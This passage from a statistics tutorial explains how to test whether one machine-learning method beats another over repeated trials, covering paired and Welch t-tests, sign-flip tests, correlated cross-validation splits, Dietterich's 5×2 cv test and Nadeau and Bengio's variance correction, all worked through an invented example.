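A's ten accuracies have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 0.602, and B's have a variance of 0.922. Dividing each by ten gives a = 0.060 and b = 0.092. For the unpaired test, the standard error of the difference is √(a + b) = √0.152, or 0.390 points. The ten paired differences have a standard deviation of only 0.374, so the standard error for the paired test is 0.374/√10, or 0.118 points.

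| | Welch's test | Paired test |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.390 | 0.118 |
| t | 1.28 | 4.23 |
| Degrees of freedom | about 17 | 9 |
| Value t must exceed (one-sided, 5%) | 1.740 | 1.833 |
| One-sided p-value | about 0.11 | about 0.001 |
| Is B also in bold? | Yes | No |

The paired test is right for this experiment because the researchers gave both methods the same training sample and seed in every trial. Welch's test would be right if they had run A and B with unrelated samples and seeds.

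### Where the gap comes from

The variance of a difference between two quantities depends on whether they move together:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Each trial contributes the product of A's deviation from its mean and B's deviation from its mean, and the covariance is the sum of these products divided by n − 1. In trial 3, for example, A was 1.2 points below its mean and B was 1.4 below, so the product is 1.68. The products from all ten trials add up to 6.23, so the covariance is 0.692. The variance of the differences is therefore 0.602 + 0.922 − 2 × 0.692 = 0.140, and its square root is the 0.374 above.

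Welch's formula has no covariance term because independent runs have a covariance of zero. In the example, the correlation (the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations) is 0.93, so pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a factor of 11. With independent runs, the researchers would need about 109 trials of each method to get the same standard error.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, states as a theorem that running both systems under the same n seeds lowers the variance of the estimated difference by 2/n times the covariance. Sharma then measures the effect in a simulated economy of 100 households, where a program learns a government's tax policy with and without a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlation between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the policy's goal and the outcome measured.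 In one comparison, the basic income changed a measure of wealth inequality by −0.039, with a paired 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

### When shared seeds help

Those correlations come from a simulator, and Sharma's proposed explanation is fairly specific to it. Learning seems to settle into one of a few distinct fiscal regimes. The seed largely determines which one, and adding a basic income shifts the policy only a little within that regime. A seed produces covariance when it affects both systems in the same direction.

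For classifiers, shared data are the most likely source. An unrepresentative training sample tends to lower both methods' scores, as in the running example, and a hard test split also lowers both.

Shared initial weights are a less dependable source of correlation between paired results. If the two methods use networks of different shapes, the same seed gives them unrelated initial weights. Even when the initial weights are identical, training with two slightly different methods can soon produce very different weights.

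*What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026) shows that the same seed can give different accuracies on different machines. The study trained the same methods twice with the same seeds, once on a graphics processor and once on a laptop. With one type of network, accuracies from the two machines had a correlation of 0.76 across seeds, and two runs with the same seed differed by about half as much as runs with unrelated seeds would. With another type, the correlation was only 0.44 to 0.47, and one seed's accuracy changed by 7.5 points. This may be partly because the two machines generated different random numbers from the same seed. Comparing two methods on one machine would avoid that problem, but the methods differ in more than hardware.

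Researchers don't need to know the correlation in advance, because the paired differences already reflect it. If the correlation is zero, pairing raises the value that t must exceed only slightly, from about 1.74 to 1.83, because the paired test has 9 degrees of freedom instead of up to 18. The correlation can also be negative, for instance if samples that favor A tend to hurt B. The paired standard error is then larger than Welch's but still correct, and Welch's test would declare differences too often.

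Bouthillier and colleagues highly recommend pairing runs by drawing a new set of seeds for each pair and using it for both methods. They give the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as the sum of the two methods' standard deviations, but it is the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example, this is 1.23 points rather than 1.74. Their recommendation is sound, but their formula exaggerates the benefit of pairing.

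### What a reader can recover from a printed table

Welch's test needs only the means, the standard errors and the number of trials, so a reader can often run it from the table alone. For the row printed as 84.8 (0.25) and 84.3 (0.30), t is 0.5/√(0.25² + 0.30²), or 1.28. The paired test also needs the covariance, and papers almost never print it. Every line below is consistent with that same printed row:

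| Correlation between A and B across trials | Standard error of the difference | Paired t | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.39 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
| 0.45 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 0.06 |
| 0.76 | 0.20 | 2.53 | 0.016 |
| 0.93 | 0.12 | 4.23 | 0.001 |

The first line is the earlier rearrangement of the same accuracies, and the last line is the actual experiment. A's lead is significant at the 5% level if the correlation is above about 0.52.

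The same arithmetic applies to the table by Shimada and colleagues, where 75.1 (0.7) appears in bold beside 76.3 (0.5) after 50 trials. Welch's test gives t = 1.40 and a p-value of about 0.08, so the bold type is consistent with an unpaired test. Under a paired test, 75.1 would have lost its bold type if the correlation between the two methods' accuracies had been above roughly 0.33. Readers can't calculate that correlation from the table.

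If authors also reported the mean paired difference and its standard error, 0.5 (0.12) in the example, readers could carry out the paired test themselves.

### One direction or two

With 9 degrees of freedom, a result is significant at the 5% level if t exceeds 1.833 in a one-sided test or |t| exceeds 2.262 in a two-sided test. For the paired data, these thresholds correspond to leads of 0.22 and 0.27 points.

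The argument for the lower threshold depends on what the researchers would do with the result. Suppose they will adopt A only if it beats B. They keep B whether A is equal or worse, so mistaking a tie for a loss does not change their decision. It then makes sense to assign the whole 5% risk of a false finding to the mistake that would change it, which is adopting a method that is no better. This makes them more likely to detect a real improvement.

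A one-sided test works only if the researchers choose the direction before they see the results. If they look at the means first and then test whether the higher one is significantly higher, they will find a significant difference whenever t is above 1.833 or below −1.833. Each happens 5% of the time when the methods are equally good, so the error rate is 10%.

The boldface rule has this problem because its reference is whichever method has the best mean. If two methods are equally accurate and the test's assumptions hold, the rule leaves one of them unbolded 10% of the time, instead of the 5% stated in the caption. Using the two-sided threshold corrects this. The result in the example stays the same, because a t of 4.23 exceeds both thresholds.

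*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) compares ways of training language models over three seeds and puts "the respective better value" in bold if a one-sided test at the 5% level is significant. In one comparison between two training algorithms, one has the bold value for how evenly the model's word vectors spread out (0.99 against 0.94) and the other has it for accuracy (0.339 against 0.333), so the direction of each test evidently came from the data.

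Their choice of threshold happens to offset some of the error. They require t to exceed 2.92, the threshold for 2 degrees of freedom, while Welch's formula gives up to 4 degrees of freedom for two sets of three runs. If the two algorithms vary equally from seed to seed, the chance of a false finding in either direction is about 4%. If one varies much more than the other, the chance is close to 10%.

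The other objection to one-sided tests is that they can hide harm. When A is much worse than B, the one-sided p-value for "A is better" is close to 1, and a paper can report the result as "not significant", just as it would a tie. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* avoided this by using two-sided tests. One rival method, which stores 80 past images and keeps training on them, was more accurate than the proposed system on nine of ten seeds. The two-sided p-value was 0.0039, which the paper reports as a significant result against its own system. A one-sided test for an improvement would have given a p-value of 0.999.

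A one-sided test therefore seems defensible when the authors compare a new method with a baseline they named in advance and also report the size and sign of the difference. It is hard to justify for a table in which any method could turn out to be the most accurate.

### Independence

The paired test requires the ten differences between A's and B's accuracies to be independent of one another, but the two accuracies within a trial can be correlated. Drawing a new training sample and seed for each trial satisfies this requirement, at least for conclusions about accuracy on the test set that all the trials share.

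Repeated draws from a single small dataset do not give independent trials. *Beyond Differences* (2026) uses the plain paired t-test on synthetic data, where every seed draws a fresh sample. It corrects the test on real data, because the random test sets for different seeds share some examples. If the ten training samples in the running example were overlapping subsets of one small pool, the p-value of 0.001 would probably be too low.

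Applying Welch's test to paired data is a different mistake, which makes the test too conservative when the correlation is positive. With the spreads in the example, a lead must reach 0.68 points to be significant under Welch's test. The standard error of the mean difference is only about 0.12, so two equally good methods would almost never produce such a lead. But the test would also usually miss a true advantage of half a point.

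### Normality

The p-values above also depend on the assumption that the paired differences are normally distributed. This is often a reasonable approximation for ordinary training runs, because an accuracy is an average over many test examples, and averages of many small contributions tend toward a normal distribution. Subtracting one method's accuracy from the other's also cancels any skew they share.

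Failed training runs are a more serious problem. Suppose B's run in trial 6 had failed and ended at 75.5% instead of 84.5%. A's lead in that trial would be 10.0 points instead of 1.0, and its mean lead would rise from 0.5 to 1.4 points. But the standard deviation of the differences would rise much more, from 0.37 to 3.04. The paired t would fall to 1.46, with a p-value of about 0.09, so B's worse result would make A's advantage no longer significant.

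Training failures can distort the result more when none occur in the ten trials. Suppose A beats B by about 0.3 points in 95% of trials, but in the other 5% A's training fails and it loses by 5.7 points. The two methods then have the same mean accuracy. In about 60% of experiments, the ten trials include no failure, so A wins all ten by similar margins and the t-test wrongly favors A. The Type I error rate is therefore about 60%, not 5%. No calculation on those ten differences could reveal the problem, because none of them is unusual.

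Ten trials are also too few for a useful check of normality. A formal test would detect only large departures, such as the failed run in trial 6, which a reader would notice without a test. Printing the individual results and saying how often training failed during development would be more useful.

### Sign-flip and Wilcoxon tests

Two other paired tests do without the normal distribution. The sign-flip test rests on the idea that if the two methods are interchangeable, a difference of 0.9 in A's favor was just as likely to be 0.9 in B's favor. The procedure is as follows:

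1. Add up the observed differences. In the example the sum is 5.0.
2. Keep the sizes of the ten differences and consider all 1,024 ways of giving them plus and minus signs.
3. Count how many of these give a sum at least as large as the observed one. The one-sided p-value is that count divided by 1,024.

Here the sizes of the ten differences add up to 5.4, and changing a difference from plus to minus lowers the sum by twice its size. The sum stays at 5.0 or above only if the sizes of the negative differences total no more than 0.2. Three patterns qualify: no negative differences, only the 0.1 negative, or only the 0.2 negative, which is the observed pattern. The p-value is 3/1,024, or about 0.003.

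The Wilcoxon signed-rank test works the same way but replaces the sizes of the differences with their ranks, from 1 for the smallest to 10 for the largest. B's single win has rank 2, and again three of the 1,024 patterns give B a total rank of 2 or less, so the p-value is the same. On other data the two tests can disagree, because the ranks don't reflect how far apart the sizes are.

The coin test from earlier used only the number of wins and gave a p-value of 11/1,024. Taking the sizes of the differences into account lowers the p-value because the one trial that B won was one of the closest.

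The failed run in trial 6 doesn't distort either test. Whether A's lead there is 1.0 or 10.0, the same three patterns qualify and the p-value stays at 3/1,024. Neither test solves the problem of the method that fails in 5% of trials, because both assume that the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero under the null hypothesis. A method that usually wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot breaks this assumption even when the two means are equal. If it won all ten trials, the p-value would be 1/1,024, but it would still be wrong to conclude that its mean is higher.

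### The smallest p-value that few trials allow

Like the coin test, these tests count sign patterns, so the number of trials, n, limits how small their p-values can be. The most favorable result, with A ahead in every trial, is one of 2ⁿ patterns, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/2ⁿ. A two-sided test also counts the opposite pattern, which doubles this minimum.

| Trials | Smallest one-sided p-value | Smallest two-sided p-value |
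|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1/16 = 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 1/32 = 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 1/64 = 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 = 0.001 | 0.002 |

Significance at the 5% level therefore takes at least five trials in a one-sided test and six in a two-sided one. Ten trials are enough, but the p-value still has a minimum, which a system reaches by winning every trial, regardless of the margin. In *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition*, the proposed system beat most of its rivals on all ten seeds, and each of those comparisons has a p-value of 0.002, whether the margin was 6.5 points or 54.7.

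This floor explains the main result of *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025). Du proposes a cautious protocol for judging small improvements. Researchers train the old and new versions under the same seeds, then compute a bootstrap interval for the mean difference by repeatedly resampling the observed differences. They claim an improvement only if the interval lies entirely above zero and a two-sided sign-flip test gives a p-value below 0.05. Du applied the protocol with three seeds to six modifications of image and text classifiers. Average gains ranged from 0.64 to 1.82 points, but none was significant under the protocol.

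With three seeds, the exact p-value cannot fall below 0.25, so even a gain of 50 points would have failed the test. Some of Du's p-values are 0.24 because the protocol samples sign patterns at random instead of listing all eight. Du acknowledges that the result follows from having so few differences, and defends the strictness as a guard against overclaiming. But with three seeds the rule gives the same answer for any data, so it provides no information about the methods.

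Du also compares the protocol with Welch's test and calls such unpaired tests optimistic. Welch's test gave p-values of 0.03 and 0.003 for two changes to a news article classifier. These results don't show that the test was wrong, because the true differences are unknown and both changes may have been real improvements. Two other comparisons had no true difference and could have been used to measure the rate of false findings. But Du ran identical code under identical seeds, so every difference was exactly zero and no test could have made an error. Running identical code under different seeds would have been a fairer check.

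With three seeds, the bootstrap interval has the opposite weakness. An average of resampled differences can't fall outside the range of the original differences, so if all three are positive, the whole interval is above zero. For two equally good methods with symmetric differences, that happens one time in eight. Du suggests that five or more seeds make the protocol less conservative, but with five the smallest possible two-sided p-value is still 0.063, so no result can pass the protocol with fewer than six.

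The t-test has no such lower limit. With three trials and 2 degrees of freedom, the paired t must exceed 2.920 in a one-sided test or 4.303 in a two-sided one, and three nearly equal differences can easily pass either threshold. The t-test gains this extra ability to reach significance by assuming a normal distribution, and three values provide almost no evidence for that assumption. Running more trials is the better remedy.

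### Testing against a single published number

Rerunning a rival method can be expensive, so authors sometimes run only their own method repeatedly and compare its mean with the score in the rival's paper or from one run of its code. The one-sample t-test does this by treating the rival's score as a fixed number:

t = (mean of own runs − rival's score) / (s / √n)

*Reasoning on Time-Series for Financial Technical Analysis* tests its model this way. It compares forecasting errors rather than accuracies, so a negative t favors the new model. The mean squared errors given earlier were 0.06661 for the new model and 0.06737 for the baseline, and the new model's standard deviation over ten seeds was 0.00054. The paper reports t = −4.42 and a one-sided p-value of 0.0008.

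Suppose instead that the rival's score came from a single run, and that the rival varies from run to run as much as the new model does. The variance of the difference is then s²/10 for the new model's mean plus s² for the rival's one run. The standard error rises from s/√10 to s√1.1, a factor of √11, or about 3.3. The t-statistic shrinks to about −1.34, and with 9 degrees of freedom the p-value is about 0.11, so the result is no longer significant.

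The evidence of improvement is much stronger for the study's other measure, mean absolute error. The new model averaged 0.17081 with a standard deviation of 0.00047, against 0.17380 for the rival, and the reported t is −20.04. After the same correction, t is about −6, with a p-value of about 0.0001. The rival's standard deviation would have to be roughly three and a half times the new model's before this difference stopped being significant. The evidence for a lower squared error depends on how many runs produced the rival's figure of 0.06737. If that figure were a mean of ten runs with the same spread, t would be about −3.1 and the improvement would be significant.

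This correction requires a guess about the rival's spread, because a single score contains no information about it. Even two or three runs of the rival would give a rough estimate and show whether the authors can reproduce the published score on their own machines.

The original formula is appropriate in one case, when the rival is a single trained model that people will use exactly as it stands, such as a commercial product. Its score on the test set is then a fixed number, and the test shows whether new training runs of the authors' method do better on average than that particular model on that test set. The test does not compare two methods, although most readers would interpret a row in an accuracy table that way.

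## When the trials are random splits of one dataset

Suppose the researchers in the invented example had a single dataset, with 3,000 labeled examples. They could not draw ten new training samples, so they shuffled the dataset ten times, each time training both methods on 2,000 examples and testing them on the other 1,000. If these splits gave the same ten paired differences as before, the paired t-test would again give t = 4.23 and a p-value of 0.001, but that p-value would now be far too small.

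### Why the splits agree with one another

Two random test sets of 1,000 from the same 3,000 examples share about 333 examples. If A does well on those, its lead grows in both trials. Two training sets share about 1,333 of their 2,000 examples, so a misleading group of training examples will also tend to affect both trials. The whole dataset may also overrepresent cases that suit A. A would then lead in most splits, however often the researchers reshuffled, even if it had no advantage in the population the data came from.

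*Inference for the Generalization Error* (Nadeau and Bengio, 1999) compares the trials to draws from a hat that holds the result of every possible split of the dataset. Ten draws are enough to estimate the average result in the hat and how much the results vary. But another dataset of 3,000 examples would give a hat with a different average, and we can't tell from the spread within one hat how much the averages vary between hats.

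So the ordinary paired t-test here tests whether A beats B on average over all splits of these particular 3,000 examples. It is valid for that purpose because the splits are independent draws given the dataset. But readers of an accuracy table usually want to know which method is better on data of this kind, and for that purpose the trials are correlated.

### The variance of a mean of correlated trials

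Let each of J paired differences have variance σ², and let any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum has J terms of σ² and J(J − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the mean:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

Adding splits does not reduce ρσ², just as it does not reduce the variance from anything else the trials share. With a correlation of 1/3, ρσ² is a third of the variance of a single trial.

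The usual formula, s²/J, misses this part entirely. Correlated results lie closer together than independent ones, so s² averages (1 − ρ)σ² rather than σ², and dividing by J then gives (1 − ρ)σ²/J. The true variance is larger by a factor of

1 + Jρ/(1 − ρ)

For ten splits and a correlation of 1/3, this factor is 6, so the t-statistic is too large by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. The table covers other numbers of splits, assuming the same correlation and normally distributed differences with the same standard deviation as in the invented example, 0.374 points.

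| Splits | Usual standard error | Standard error allowing for the correlation | Type I error rate of the uncorrected one-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.313 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.118 | 0.290 | 24% |
| 30 | 0.068 | 0.273 | 34% |
| 100 | 0.037 | 0.267 | 41% |

More splits make the uncorrected test worse, because the reported standard error keeps falling while the true one hardly changes. As the number of splits grows, the one-sided error rate approaches 50%. When two methods are equally good, the boldface rule's error rate is twice the one-sided rate, so with ten splits it would err about 47% of the time.

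### Dietterich's experiments

Dietterich measured how often five tests make this kind of mistake. At the time, the resampled t-test was the most popular of them in machine learning.

- McNemar's test uses one split and looks only at the test examples that exactly one of the two trained classifiers gets wrong.
- The difference-of-proportions test also uses one split, but compares the two error rates as if they came from separate test sets.
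- The resampled t-test is the paired t-test applied to repeated random splits.
- The cross-validated t-test applies the paired t-test to the differences from k-fold cross-validation, one for each of the k parts of the data.
- The 5×2 cv test, which Dietterich proposed, uses five rounds of twofold cross-validation.

The first experiment involved no learning. Dietterich set up an artificial population in two halves. Method A had a low error rate on one half and method B a high one, and the rates were swapped on the other half. He repeatedly drew a dataset from this population, decided at random whether each method got each test example wrong, and applied the five tests. Because the two methods were equally accurate overall, every significant result was a Type I error.

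The resampled t-test does poorly on this population. Suppose the error rates are 5% and 15% (invented figures) and a dataset of 300 happens to contain 160 examples from the half that suits A. A's expected error rate on this dataset is then 9.7% and B's is 10.3%. More than a quarter of datasets of this size are at least that unbalanced in one direction or the other. Random splits of the dataset have the same imbalance on average, so with enough splits the test will give a significant result.

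The resampled t-test had a much higher Type I error rate than the other tests, and the rate rose with the number of splits. The difference-of-proportions test also exceeded its target rate. It ignores how often the two classifiers disagree. A gap of ten errors is unremarkable if A alone is wrong on 40 test examples and B alone on 30, but it is strong evidence of a difference if A alone is wrong on ten and B alone on none. McNemar's test distinguishes these cases. It stayed within its target rate, as did the cross-validated and 5×2 cv tests.

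Dietterich designed the population as a worst case, so the resampled t-test might do better on ordinary data. But the simulation redrew each method's errors in every trial, even on examples from earlier test sets. Real methods tend to repeat their mistakes, which would make results from real splits more alike than those from the simulated ones.

Dietterich's second experiment used two real learning algorithms: the decision-tree program C4.5 and a nearest-neighbor method, which gives each new example the class of the most similar training example. He needed the two to be equally accurate, so he made the better one worse on each dataset. On an artificial problem and a letter-recognition dataset, he gave the nearest-neighbor method a badly weighted measure of similarity. On a diabetes dataset, he made C4.5 make random errors. The tests require training on different shares of the data, so he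 repeated the adjustment for each size of training set.

He had already dropped the resampled t-test because of its error rate and the computation it required, so his verdict that it "should never be employed" rests only on the artificial population. Of the four remaining tests, only the cross-validated t-test exceeded its intended error rate, reaching up to twice that rate.

The test sets in one round of cross-validation never overlap, so the excess probably comes from the training sets, which the first experiment did not model. With ten parts, any two training sets share eight of their nine parts. Dietterich checked this on the letter-recognition task and found a statistically significant correlation between the differences from two parts of the same cross-validation, but none when the results came from separate datasets.

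The cross-validated t-test was also the most powerful by a wide margin, so Dietterich recommends it where missing a real difference would be the worse mistake. The 5×2 cv test was slightly more powerful than McNemar's. Still, none of the tests was very powerful. On letter recognition, they detected a gap of at least ten percentage points between the methods only about a third of the time. For everyday use, Dietterich recommends the 5×2 cv test if researchers can run each method ten times and McNemar's test if they can run each only once. He calls his conclusions tentative because they come from two algorithms and three datasets.

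### Nadeau and Bengio's correction

If researchers knew the correlation ρ, they could multiply the usual variance estimate by 1 + Jρ/(1 − ρ). Nadeau and Bengio found no good way to estimate ρ, so they substituted a guess that depends only on the sizes of the training and test sets.

The guess comes from pretending that the result on a test example depends only on that example, not on the choice of training examples. Each example then has a fixed number, such as 1 if only A classifies it correctly, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. Let v be the variance of this number over the population, n₁ the size of the training set and n₂ the size of the test set.

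1. Each trial's result is an average over n₂ test examples, so its variance is v/n₂.
2. Pick one example at random from each of two test sets. They are the same example with probability 1/(n₁ + n₂), and otherwise they are independent. The covariance between the two trials is therefore v/(n₁ + n₂).
3. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of n₂/(n₁ + n₂), which is simply the share of the data used for testing.

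With this value, ρ/(1 − ρ) equals n₂/n₁. The estimated variance of the mean changes from s²/J to

s² × (1/J + n₂/n₁)

The corrected t-statistic is the mean difference divided by the square root of this, still with J − 1 degrees of freedom. The table below shows it for the ten differences in the invented example.

| | Independent trials | Splits with 80% for training | Splits with two thirds for training |
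|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed correlation | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Standard error of the mean difference | 0.118 | 0.221 | 0.290 |
| t | 4.23 | 2.26 | 1.73 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.06 |

If two thirds of the data is used for training, A's lead is no longer significant at the 5% level, and B would also be in bold. If 80% is used, the lead is significant in the one-sided test, but the t statistic is just below the two-sided threshold of 2.262.

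Smaller test sets get a smaller correction, but researchers gain little by shrinking them because accuracy varies more on a small test set, which increases s. Under the approximation, the two effects cancel when there are many splits, and the variance of the mean approaches v/(n₁ + n₂), the same as if each example in the dataset had been tested once.

Nadeau and Bengio call their substitute for the correlation ρ "very naive". They expect it to work for methods whose predictions change little from one training set to the next, such as support vector machines, and less well for decision trees and nearest-neighbor methods. The correction will be too strict if the true correlation is lower than the substitute, and too lenient if it is higher.

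To test it, Nadeau and Bengio deliberately chose the difficult kind of method. They drew 500 datasets of 300 examples each from the 20,000 in the letter-recognition collection. On each dataset, they compared a decision tree with a nearest-neighbor method that they had weakened to match the tree's performance, as Dietterich had done. They used two-sided tests at the 10% level.

The uncorrected resampled t-test had what they call a "ridiculously high" Type I error rate with real learning algorithms, evidence that Dietterich's verdict lacked. In one comparison with 15 splits and a fifth as many test examples as training examples, the approximation behind the correction implies that the uncorrected test has an error rate of about 39% instead of 10%. The corrected test's error rate was close to 10%, and in their other simulations it was usually at or slightly below the intended level. Using more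 than 15 splits added little power.

A single-split t-test closely related to McNemar's test also rejected too often, which fits less well with Dietterich's experiments, where McNemar's test never exceeded its target rejection rate. A single-split test ignores the variation due to the training sample, so whether it rejects too often can depend on the problem.

Nadeau and Bengio also proposed a more cautious test, the conservative Z. It cuts the dataset in half at random, runs the repeated splits separately within each half, and compares the two averages. Because the halves share no examples, half the squared difference between their averages is an unbiased estimate of the variance of such an average, but for smaller training sets. They conjecture that smaller training sets usually make results more variable, in which case the estimate tends to be too large rather than too small. Repeating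 the halving about ten times makes the estimate more stable but takes about ten times as much computation. The corrected t-test needs no extra training runs and had about the same power, so it is the more practical choice for most tables.

### Five rounds of twofold cross-validation

The 5×2 cv test takes a different approach and avoids overlap within each round. The researchers divide the data at random into two halves, train both methods on one half and test on the other, and then swap the halves. This gives two differences, d₁ and d₂, whose estimated variance is (d₁ − d₂)²/2. They do this five times. The test statistic is

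t = first difference of the first round / √(average of the five variances)

and Dietterich compares it with the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom.

Dietterich used only one of the ten differences in the numerator, though this seems wasteful, because the average over the parts of a cross-validation was occasionally far off, which produced the false findings in his early trials. Even the two halves of one round are not quite independent. Suppose a nearest-neighbor method is applied to data in which one class forms a small cluster. If the whole cluster falls in one half, both runs do worse, the first because it has no training examples of that class and the second because some of the cluster's examples are the nearest neighbors of test examples from other classes. Dietterich also chose five rounds empirically, because both fewer and more rounds raised the error rate.

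If we treat the ten differences in the invented example, in order, as five such rounds, the rounds have variances of 0.32, 0.045, 0.72, 0.045 and 0.08. The average variance is 0.242, and its square root is 0.492. The first difference is 0.9, so t is 0.9/0.492 = 1.83, below the one-sided threshold of 2.015.

But which round comes first is arbitrary, as is which half comes first within a round. With the 1.0 from trial 6 in the numerator, t would be 2.03 and A's lead would be significant. With the −0.2 from trial 5, t would be −0.41. Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, noticed this dependence on factors that should not matter and proposed a version that uses all ten differences:

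F = sum of the ten squared differences / (2 × sum of the five variances)

The result no longer depends on the order. Under the null hypothesis, F approximately follows an F distribution with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom. In the example, F is 3.76/2.42, or 1.55, far below the 4.74 needed for significance at the 5% level. Squaring the differences discards their signs, so the test is two-sided, and A's lead in nine of the ten trials does not count in its favor. In Alpaydin's simulations the F version had a lower Type I error rate and more power than the original.

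The main objection to the 5×2 cv test is still its low power. Nadeau and Bengio found in simulation that it had less power than the corrected t-test and the conservative Z, even when they discarded 40% of the data before applying those two. They attribute this to the 5×2 cv test using a single difference, while the other two tests averaged 15.

Bouckaert and Frank (2004), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Significance Tests for Comparing Learning Algorithms*, argue that sensitivity to the random partition should count against a test in its own right. Two researchers with the same data, methods and test should reach the same conclusion. The example suggests that the original 5×2 cv test is very sensitive to the partition, but the corrected t-test is also sensitive when it uses only ten splits. Another ten splits of the same 3,000 examples would typically shift the mean lead by about 0.17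 points and the corrected t by about 0.6. One researcher could easily get a t of 1.73 and another 2.1, on opposite sides of the threshold. With 100 splits, the typical shift in t would be about 0.2. Extra splits therefore make a result more repeatable, though they do little to reduce the uncertainty that comes from having one dataset.

### Why nobody has an exact formula

Estimating the variance from the data would be better than guessing the correlation. But Bengio and Grandvalet (2003) proved in *No unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that, for k-fold cross-validation, no formula gives an unbiased estimate for every distribution of the data.

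One round of cross-validation gives one test result for each of n examples. The variance of the mean of these results is a weighted sum of three unknown quantities: the variance of a single result, the covariance of two results from the same part, and the covariance of two results from different parts. If each part contains m examples, the weights are 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, which add up to 1.

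When the three quantities are estimated from squares and pairwise products of the results, the expected value of each square or product is a covariance plus μ², where μ is the unknown true mean. Removing μ² requires weights that add up to 0, but the formula for the variance requires weights that add up to 1, so no weighted sum of these terms is an unbiased estimate of the variance. Subtracting the square of the observed mean does not help, because its expected value exceeds μ² by exactly the variance being estimated. Nadeau and Bengio prove a similar result for random splits.

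The proof rules out an unbiased estimator, but approximate estimators are still possible, as are intervals for a narrower quantity. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle et al., 2020) shows that a simple variance estimate becomes accurate as the dataset grows, provided the method is stable enough. Its intervals are for the average error of the classifiers trained during cross-validation, so they do not cover the variation from drawing a new training sample. *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) shows that the usual intervals can be much too narrow and proposes nested cross-validation, which runs further cross-validations inside the first to estimate the error of the cross-validation estimate.

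Schulz-Kümpel and Fischer (2024) compare 13 ways of constructing confidence intervals for the error of a learning method, looking at how often the intervals contain the true value, how wide they are and how long they take to compute. They recommend only some of these methods, and have published their datasets and code for testing other methods.

### Whether more splits are worth running

If the researchers in the invented example ran 100 splits with two thirds of the data for training, and got the same mean lead and standard deviation, the corrected t would rise only from 1.73 to 1.87. But with 99 degrees of freedom the threshold would fall from 1.83 to 1.66, so A's lead would become significant. The factor 1/J + n₂/n₁ would be 0.51, and 0.50 of that would come from n₂/n₁, the term based on Nadeau and Bengio's guess. The result would therefore depend almost entirely on whether that guess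 is right.

Eve and colleagues measured the precision of repeated splitting on datasets large enough to measure each trained classifier's true performance. They express it as the sample gain, which is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to match the precision of several splits. Under Nadeau and Bengio's approximation, J splits that each hold out a fraction r of the data for testing have a gain of 1/(r + (1 − r)/J), so with 20% held out, the gain cannot exceed 5 however many splits are used.

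For some methods, this prediction was very accurate. The figures below are for 200 splits of simulated data with a numerical outcome. Each split had 1,000 training examples and used 20% of the data for testing.

| Method | Gain under the approximation | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, a stable linear method | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| ExtraTrees, an average over many randomized trees | 4.9 | 4.9 |
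| Small neural network | 4.9 | 10 |
| Regression on randomly drawn features | 4.9 | 15 |

On real data (medical images and customer reviews), the gain reached about 11 after only 20 splits in the best case, compared with the 4.2 given by the approximation.

The pattern fits what the approximation assumes. Ridge regression makes nearly the same errors on a test example whichever training set it is fitted to, so testing on that example again adds almost no information. A retrained neural network may make a different error, so testing it again adds some. Eve and colleagues use the first few splits to estimate how much of the information is repeated. For the test examples that two splits share, they compute the correlation between the two trained models' errors, then multiply it by the test share. They call the result the redundancy. Over 663 simulated configurations, redundancy after three splits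 had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the gain after 20, so researchers can use it to decide whether to run more splits.

These findings suggest that the corrected t-test may be too strict for unstable methods, but they do not justify a weaker correction, for two reasons. First, the sample gain covers only the error from testing on a limited number of examples. It leaves out how much a trained classifier's true accuracy depends on the training sample, and any two training sets in the study shared about 80% of their examples, because each used 80% of the data. Second, the gain describes the score of one method, whereas a paired test needs the correlation between differences, which cannot be calculated from the separate gains of A and B.

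Eve and colleagues also tried significance tests within a single cross-validation run. The tests detected real differences far less often than the run ranked the methods correctly, and using more splits did not change this at the sample sizes they studied. Repeated splitting is therefore a good way to get an accurate mean, but it does not make a small dataset sufficient to prove that one method is better.

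Extra splits can also change which method looks better. With 3,000 training examples from a collection of customer reviews, the language model BERT was slightly more accurate on average than XLM-RoBERTa. XLM-RoBERTa did better on most individual splits, but its mean was lower because its training sometimes failed badly. BERT came out ahead in only 24% of comparisons that used a single split and in 56% of those that averaged 20 splits, which is only slightly better than chance.

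### Training samples drawn from one pool

Many experiments fall between fresh data and random splits. Researchers keep a fixed test set and draw a new training sample from a larger pool for each trial. If each sample contains m of the pool's N examples, two samples share a fraction m/N of their examples on average, so a larger pool reduces the overlap.

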